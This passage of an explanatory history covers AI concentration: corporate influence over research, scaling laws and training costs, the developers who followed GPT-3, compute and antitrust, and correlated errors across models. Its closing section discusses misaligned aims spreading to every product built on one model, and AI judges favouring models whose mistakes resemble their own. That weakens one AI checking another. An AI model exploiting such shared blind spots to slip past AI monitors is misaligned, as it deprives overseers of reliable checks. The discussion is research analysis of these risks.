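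Reuters had already reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers on one paper to "strike a positive tone". This is broader and better evidence of interference than Gebru's case alone, since it had nothing to do with her dispute. "Stochastic Parrots" came out anyway in March 2021 and became one of the most widely read papers on language models.

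### The argument about capture

Meredith Whittaker had worked at Google and helped to organise its staff protests. In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, she argued that AI's progress since 2012 came less from new ideas than from data and computing power that large technology companies controlled. Those companies could therefore define progress as whatever needed their resources. University researchers who wanted to take part had to rely on company grants, cloud credits or joint appointments, and people who rely on sponsors hesitate to criticise them. Whittaker compared this to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War.

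Her account is weakest at the start, since AlexNet came from a university team using a home computer. It fits the years after about 2016 much better, once large clusters began to matter.

Whittaker also doubted that a public research cloud would help, because the government would probably rent it from the same companies. Whether it would help depends on the details. Renting would still pay the companies and leave them some control over the terms, but a researcher with a government grant would no longer need a company's approval for a project.

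Marciniak (2026) makes a narrower, more testable claim in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. He argues that a company's private decisions threaten people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed, and that size alone is not the problem. By this standard, a professor who could switch to another sponsor is in much less danger than one whose whole project runs on a single company's model.

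### What the studies measured

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, published in 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to count the financial ties between AI professors and large technology companies. The paper compares technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for research to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. The Abdallas looked at the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58 percent) had received money from a large technology company.

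They then looked at 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, and again 58 percent had received such funding. When they also counted past jobs, internships and other ties, the number rose to 32.

The funding of the other 52 professors is unknown, so the overall share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of them had company funding, to 74 percent, if all of them did. Four rich universities are also a poor guide to the rest. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company money than their colleagues, though one would expect a difference if companies were buying off likely critics. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that companies fund AI researchers in general, including those who work on ethics.

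That could still affect what people write, of course. A professor may soften a criticism without anyone asking.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences line by line to see what the writers presented as good about their work. Half the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and half from 2018 and 2019. The qualities they found most often included performance, generalisation (working on new data) and efficiency. Only 15 papers connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed possible harm.

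The share of papers with company authors or funding rose from 45 percent in the earlier years to 79 percent in the later ones. But academic computer scientists seem to have had a habit of not discussing harm before companies took on this larger role. If only one paper in the whole sample discussed harm, then the papers from 2008 and 2009 left it out too. Companies may have had little reason to change the habit.

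### Whom researchers trusted

In autumn 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the same two conferences how much they trusted various bodies to develop and use AI in the public interest. The results, from 524 people, appeared in 2021 in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries.

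The respondents also overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected much less to work on military logistics. Google's employees therefore had the support of most of their profession on weapons. About two thirds of the respondents wanted AI safety research to get higher priority, and 59 percent wanted institutions to review research for possible harm before publication.

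Only about one in six of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also came before Gebru's departure. It still shows that most researchers did not share the critics' deep distrust of companies, but most respondents would have preferred to give the job to bodies that had almost no power over frontier AI.

### Safety research that companies paid for

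The best reply to the critics is that companies paid for much of the work on AI's dangers. Researchers from Google and OpenAI helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped turn worries about misaligned AI into practical research questions. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements, which became a standard way to make language models follow instructions. Gebru and Mitchell also did some of their most influential work while working at Google.

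In its *AI Responsibility Update* (2025), Google counts more than 300 papers by its staff on responsibility and safety. That number is hard to interpret because it includes very different kinds of work, and because a company could publish hundreds of useful papers while blocking the few that would hurt its business. Companies benefit from research on making models obey them, but not from papers arguing that nobody should build those models. One would therefore expect them to support work on misalignment more than work on their own power, and the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" fits that pattern.

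Funding data cannot settle this without information about what the researchers concluded. The tobacco research that the Abdallas use for comparison included that information. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

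A similar study of AI would compare what funded and unfunded researchers say about the same question, such as whether companies should release a certain kind of model. This would be harder than it was for smoking, because there is much less agreement about the right answer. If the two groups differed, companies might have changed researchers' minds or chosen to fund those who already agreed with them. Following the same researchers before and after they received a grant would help distinguish these explanations, but it would still miss any paper that a company had persuaded researchers to withdraw.

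## 2020 to 2022: The cost of the largest models and who could pay it

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula, based on measurements, that predicted how much a language model would improve if they spent more on training it. Meredith Whittaker thought technology companies had come to define progress in AI as whatever needed their data and computing power, but for language models the measurements supported the companies. GPT-3 followed four months after the formula, and Meta, the first company to copy it openly, took almost two years.

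### What the scaling laws predicted

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a 10 percent chance, and a loss of 1.6 means 20 percent.

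Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that if a developer divides its training compute, *C*, sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss is

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *C*₀ is a constant. Researchers call a formula like this a *scaling law*.

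The exponent is small, so multiplying the compute by ten reduces the loss by only 11 percent, and reducing it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again. For the compute OpenAI used on GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 17 percent. For a hundredth of that compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.22, or a probability of 11 percent.

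But the improvement was also very regular, and the relationship held as compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million. A lab could train a series of cheap models, draw a line through their losses, and roughly predict the loss of a model that cost a hundred times as much. An executive deciding whether to approve a training run costing millions of dollars would much prefer that prediction to a claim that a new idea might work.

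Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's size mattered much more than its shape. A network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48. A rival could therefore get similar results without OpenAI's exact design, but it still needed the computing power.

The formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A company could know fairly well how much better a larger model would predict text but have little idea what else the model could do. The company would find out by testing the model after paying to train it, when there was a strong reason to release it.

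The formulas also had to fail eventually, because at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP they predicted a lower loss than the amount of training data could support. OpenAI used more than a third of that much compute to train GPT-3. However, Kaplan and colleagues thought their estimate of the breaking point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Smaller models and more data

A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose how large to make the model. Training takes about

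*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model twice as large can therefore see only half as much text for the same money.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make its model about five times larger and use only twice as much text. They recommended this even though, in their formulas, doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. It therefore seemed best to train a very large model and stop early.

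In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make its model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

One of their methods was to fix a compute budget, train models of many sizes with it, and see which did best. They repeated this for nine budgets. Another was to fit all the results to a formula with separate terms for size and data:

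*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is for having too little data. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, GPT-3's loss includes a penalty of about 0.06 for parameters and about 0.25 for data, so extra text would have reduced its loss far more than extra parameters.

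Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Developers usually let the training algorithm make large adjustments early in a run and small ones near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through were worse than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

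Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
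| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. DeepMind made only one comparison at this scale, because large runs were too expensive even for it to repeat at several sizes.

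*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the precision of Hoffmann and colleagues' results. Their fitted formula put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, an implausibly narrow range for a fit to a few hundred models. That is a good reason to doubt the third decimal place, but their other two methods also indicated that models should be trained on much more data.

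The discovery helped both followers and leaders. A follower could now match GPT-3 with about a third of its compute, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier of how other developers caught up with GPT-3. A company that could afford twelve times GPT-3's compute could train a model of the same size on 3.7 trillion tokens, the best amount for that size, and would get a much better model. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher because it was smaller, which matters a lot to a company with millions of users.

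### GPT-3's bill

The formula for training compute also gives a rough price for GPT-3:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If one processor does 28 trillion operations a second, this takes about 3.1 million processor-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $4.7 million. OpenAI would have needed some 13,000 processors to finish in ten days, which Ilya Sutskever had thought was about the right length for a training run.

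Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. It assumed a theoretical speed for Nvidia's V100 chip and the lowest rental price it could find on a three-year commitment.

This is the price of one run that works the first time. Cottier's estimates give a better idea of what a developer had to spend, though his ranges are very wide:

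| Cost | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's final training run | $12 million | $5–33 million |
| All computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $15–130 million |
| Salaries for an average project of this kind | $1.7 million | $0.4–3.9 million |
| Collecting GPT-3's raw training text | $0.7 million | $0.3–1.3 million |

By these estimates, about three quarters of OpenAI's computing bill for GPT-3 came from work other than the final training run. The salary figures leave out benefits and whatever a company had to pay to attract people who already knew how to train large models.

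Someone also had to pay to build the cluster. Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs. If each had cost $10,000, the GPUs alone would have cost $100 million, before the buildings, networking and power supply. A customer who rents a cluster by the hour pays only a small part of this, but another company must first risk the money to build it.

Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. At Lambda's rates, the final run would have cost about $38 million. Google used its own chips, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that technology companies pay much less for their own computing than their customers do, although Google first had to pay to develop the chips. Google's sister lab DeepMind had published the Chinchilla results only a week before Google announced PaLM. By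 DeepMind's rule, PaLM was much too large for the amount of text Google used, so Google had spent a lot of that money inefficiently.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. For GPT-4, they put chips and staff at tens of millions of dollars each, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the model used up. *Report on frontier model training*, a forum post, estimates a total of about half a billion dollars, based partly on leaks that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on computing and data in 2022. The evidence for this estimate is weaker, but it is closer to what a new competitor would have had to raise, because the competitor would also have had to pay for its mistakes.

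### Who followed GPT-3

Cottier called a model *GPT-3-like* if it was a general language model of the same broad design and its developer had used comparable training compute. These are some of the main ones, dated by announcement except for Gopher:

| Model | Main developers | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7, when training finished |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 12 |
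| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 14 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 16 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 16 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | 22 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 23 |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and academic partners | 26 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI (China) | 26 |

DeepMind caught up with OpenAI fastest. It finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The delay was a reasonable precaution, but because of it, outsiders in 2021 did not know that another company had a model better than GPT-3.

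DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines to build GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and would improve so predictably with scale. OpenAI gave them that insight by publishing its results. He estimates that without the papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer (his range is one to eighteen) to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3.

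Meta set out to copy GPT-3. OPT-175B needed a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3, and its final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips that were up to six times as efficient. On 14 tests, OPT-175B was on average about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3. Meta let approved researchers download the weights, which *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, describes as a turning point. Groups that wanted the weights of such a model had mostly needed to develop one through their own research, but after OPT-175B most got them from a developer that had published its copy.

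BLOOM is the best example of a model that did not depend on a technology giant. Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models, organised a large group of academic and independent researchers. They trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, using computing time worth about $3.4 million from French state agencies, and released the model for anyone to download.

The Chinese projects also mixed companies, universities and the state. A Tsinghua University group built GLM-130B, and the startup Zhipu.AI paid for the computing. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan with help from the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. The same laboratory had worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, which had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training compute. PanGu-α was probably less capable than GPT-3 by a clear margin.

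Cottier was 85 percent confident that in the two years after GPT-3, no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model by itself. Every known comparable model involved a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, came closest without such a company in charge. A cloud company, CoreWeave, lent it the hardware, and two people did most of the work. Its GPT-NeoX-20B, finished in January 2022, had 20 billion parameters and used about a third of GPT-3's compute. The group saved about a month by copying the training settings that OpenAI had published, but it lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code, and perhaps another four weeks preparing data.

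Cottier concluded that the price of computing was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by expertise. Money could make up for some lack of skill. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3, because they would have had to avoid nearly every mistake. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. These are rough judgements based on a handful of models, but the ranking is fairly safe because he estimated that computing cost about sixteen times as much as salaries.

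Using a finished model was far cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

### Chips and cloud computing

Most of these developers depended on the same suppliers. Nearly everyone outside Google used GPUs designed by Nvidia for large models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced AI chips and also makes Google's. Google could therefore do without Nvidia, but it could not easily train a frontier model without TSMC.

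A developer that could not buy thousands of chips had to rent them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market. Microsoft and Google were also training their own large models, which gave them a reason to favour their own labs over customers who competed with them. OpenAI had solved this problem by making Microsoft a partner, but this left it dependent on Microsoft.

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, who had earlier examined whether AI companies could legally cooperate, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that competition lawyers had paid too little attention to computing power. They looked at four parts of competition law:

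- *Merger control* lets regulators block a company from buying a supplier or a rival. Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy the chip designer Arm in February 2022, after regulators objected.
- *Abuse of dominance* covers a powerful company that treats customers or competitors unfairly, for example a cloud company that charges rival AI labs more.
- *State aid* rules limit the subsidies that governments can give to favoured companies, such as chipmakers.
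- *Cartel* rules forbid competitors from fixing prices or dividing up a market.

Belfield and Hua also thought computing power was a good thing to regulate because it made problems easier to detect and correct. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure how good a company's ideas are, and it can order a cloud company to serve that company's competitors. In a later version of *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield extended the argument to the APIs through which companies sell access to their models.

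The same bottleneck is useful to governments. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. One set of rules was enough because so few companies made such chips. Until then, Chinese developers had kept fairly close to GPT-3, partly by using Nvidia's chips.

Some suppliers gain from having more AI developers, and others may not. Nvidia would earn more from ten companies racing to build larger models than from one careful project with no rival, while a cloud company with its own AI lab may prefer fewer competitors. Breaking up the supply chain could therefore make computing cheaper and fairer for developers without making any of them more cautious.

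### Does cost still decide who leads?

Developers now need much less computing power to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this requirement falls. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then measures how much models improved beyond what extra computing power would explain.

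To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the differences between models showed the effect of compute alone. The researchers estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The three families gave separate estimates of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers were themselves suspicious of the highest estimate.

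At sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 15 months. At fourfold it would take about 20 months, and at twentyfold about nine months. This assumes that the follower can learn the new methods, which leading companies publish much less often than they did in 2020. The leader also has those methods and would have a better model by then.

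In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within roughly four months of progress of each other. They included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only in 2023. A newcomer with enough money could evidently still reach the frontier quickly, though Musk was not a typical newcomer. Developers with less money can avoid most of the cost of pre-training by starting from published weights, which several Chinese companies release for many of their best models.

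Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer.

That is only five times GPT-4's estimated total. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown fivefold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's would have grown more than a hundredfold between GPT-4 and the spring of 2026. Anthropic may be unusually efficient, or outsiders may have overestimated how much compute companies use.

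If a modern chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. That is far beyond a university's budget, but hundreds of companies and many governments could pay it.

They would still have to know how to train the model. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. GPT-3 already cost about four times as much in total as its final run did. If the final run is now an even smaller share of the total cost, its price is a weaker guide to who can compete. A company that owns a huge number of chips can test more ideas, even if its best model does not need all those chips.

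Outsiders also cannot copy models they have not seen. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out three unreleased Anthropic models in the data that Kaplan published. The newest, from November, scored well above the best Claude model the public could use.

OpenAI's progress has accelerated too. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the company's published figures on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Since early 2026, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures alone do not show how much of this came from extra compute and how much from better methods, which is what a competitor would most want to know.

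When training takes less computing power, regulating AI by computing power also becomes less reliable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so its very largest could have used more computing power. Anthropic has not published how much each model used, so a government that wanted to set the right limit would have to ask the company.

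## 2021 and 2022: Many products built on one model

Few companies could afford to train a model like GPT-3, but many more could build products on one. By late 2022, hundreds of applications used GPT-3, and people were downloading BERT, Google's 2018 language model, about 24 million times a month. A flaw in a model like these could appear in all the products built on it at once, whoever owned them.

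A large group of Stanford researchers named these models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined a *foundation model* as a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. By then, nearly all the best language systems were adapted from a few such models. The group warned that adapted models inherit the defects of the original, so one defect can affect many products.

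Products can also share a flaw without sharing a model. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet often relied on green background grass to recognise a cow. Two companies that trained separate classifiers on the same photographs could both end up with this flaw.

### Ten employers

Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with software, and each program wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second, every employer wrongly rejects the same people.

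Real systems lie in between, and even a little sharing can greatly increase the number of suitable applicants whom every program rejects. Suppose one suitable applicant in a hundred has an unusual CV that all ten programs reject. The programs' other errors are independent, and each program wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten overall. The correlation between any two programs' errors would be only 0.09, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All ten programs would reject about one suitable applicant in a hundred, a hundred million times as many as if all their errors were independent.

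### Why firms choose the same algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm has no special flaw and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

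A hypothetical example, calculated with one of the paper's ranking models, shows the problem. Only one of three candidates is any good. A human evaluator ranks her first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does 61 percent of the time.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate |
|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 44.2% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a human | 46.5% with the algorithm, 43.0% with the human |
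| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When they share a ranking and the first firm misses the good candidate, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas an independent evaluator would have assessed her separately. Each firm's gain from switching also comes partly at its rival's expense, because a firm with a better ranking is more likely to hire her first.

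Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must on average be better than its second. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

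The losses can be small, about 4 percent in one of the paper's examples. With three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than people, everyone gains from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the losses in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result is more useful for explaining incentives, because a firm that pays for an independent judgement gives some of the benefit to its competitors.

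Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up unemployed whether or not firms share an algorithm. If ten employers all want the same person, nine of them have to hire someone further down the list. This is a good reply about jobs, but it does not work where there is no quota to fill, as in medical diagnosis, where missing one patient's disease does not lead a model to find another's.

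### Does sharing a model spread its errors?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people. Their score was the share of people whom every system failed, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, the expected share failed by both is 1 percent. If the actual share is 3 percent, the score is 3.

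They first tested shared training data, using records of 1,000 German loans and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Small models predicted things like whether someone was a good credit risk, had a job or had health insurance. The models for different tasks learned from either the same people or different people drawn from the same population. Sharing data usually raised the score. The models' average accuracy hardly changed, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an ordinary test for racial bias could miss it too.

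The results for sharing a foundation model were less clear. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some using CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and others trained from scratch. The systems built on CLIP failed on the same photographs less often than those trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that the systems trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much wider range of images.

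The overlap in failures also depended on how developers adapted the model. Failures overlapped more when developers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained all its weights. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, in tests on film reviews, news and other text. But a third method, which left 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, led to about as little overlap as full retraining, so how much of a model products share is a poor guide to how much their failures will overlap.

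These experiments used different tasks, such as finding earrings and finding necklaces, but employers in a monoculture all do roughly the same task. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by studying 4.2 million real job applications from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants had played online games run by pymetrics, a company that trained models to screen applicants for 156 employers.

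The models rejected about 42 percent of applications. If their decisions had been independent, about 3 percent of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected every time, but 10 percent were. Among those who applied for ten, 4 percent were rejected every time. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, where the rate of rejection by every company was about what independent decisions would produce.

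This is good evidence that outcomes were linked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing an algorithm. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant everywhere, even if the models were very different. The researchers also didn't separately measure who was suited to the jobs, and some people who failed every time may have been poor candidates. Still, when the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant passed at least 52.

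### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

An employer worried about monoculture could buy a model from another company, but that helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The study compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

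Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer looks much more plausible than the others, good models will tend to choose it, as people might. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for each model's confidence. They also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. But their measure treats all wrong options as equally plausible, so it does not fully rule out this explanation.

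Forecasts and numerical estimates avoid the problem because there are no wrong options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the correlation between different models was 0.59. If *n* estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

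*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are therefore worth only about 1.65 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth 1.68. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of June 2026. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about 2 percent. Pairwise correlations can miss a small set of problems that every model fails, like the unusual CVs in the hiring example.

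For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer, perhaps partly because some models guessed correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Most work that companies give to AI has no answer options, so multiple-choice tests probably make a group of models look safer than it is.

The similarity may arise because companies train on much of the same text, use similar designs and sometimes train one model on another's output. Having more suppliers would still protect customers if one company's service failed or someone tampered with its model, but it would protect them much less against mistakes that come from shared data and methods.

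### Repairing a shared flaw

The best argument for sharing a model is that its developer can fix a flaw once for everyone. With ten separate models, somebody might have to find and fix ten different flaws. The 2021 Stanford report acknowledges that any improvement to a foundation model can immediately benefit the systems built on it. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm.

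The pymetrics data partly support them. The company's own researchers had combined all the positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. The outside researchers looked at each position separately and found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6 percent. They could do this because one company held the records of 156 employers, but they needed that company's permission.

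A repair to a model also has to reach the products built on it. OpenAI could update GPT-3 on its own machines, but Google could not change copies of BERT that people had already downloaded. Developers also need to hear about flaws, and in 2021 companies that adapted a model had no automatic way to report them to its developer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that regulators need to intervene because a developer with few competitors is under too little market pressure to deal with these risks. Even with good reporting, fixing a flaw once for everyone works only if the first failures are small enough for developers to learn from them.

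### From wrong answers to misaligned aims

None of these experiments tested for misalignment. Two models may fail the same maths problem because neither can solve it, which reveals little about what they would try to do with the abilities they do have. Companies also reward different behaviour in post-training. So similar mistakes are weak evidence that models from different companies would develop the same unintended aims.

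The argument is stronger for products built on a single model. If training has given that model an unintended aim, every product starts with that aim, and a customer that only writes instructions for the model does not change its weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that large numbers of AI agents may run on a few similar models and so fail in the same ways. The reply about a fixed number of jobs does not answer this concern, because nothing limits how many agents can misbehave at once.

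The research on shared errors applies most directly to safety when developers use one AI to check another. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

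Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

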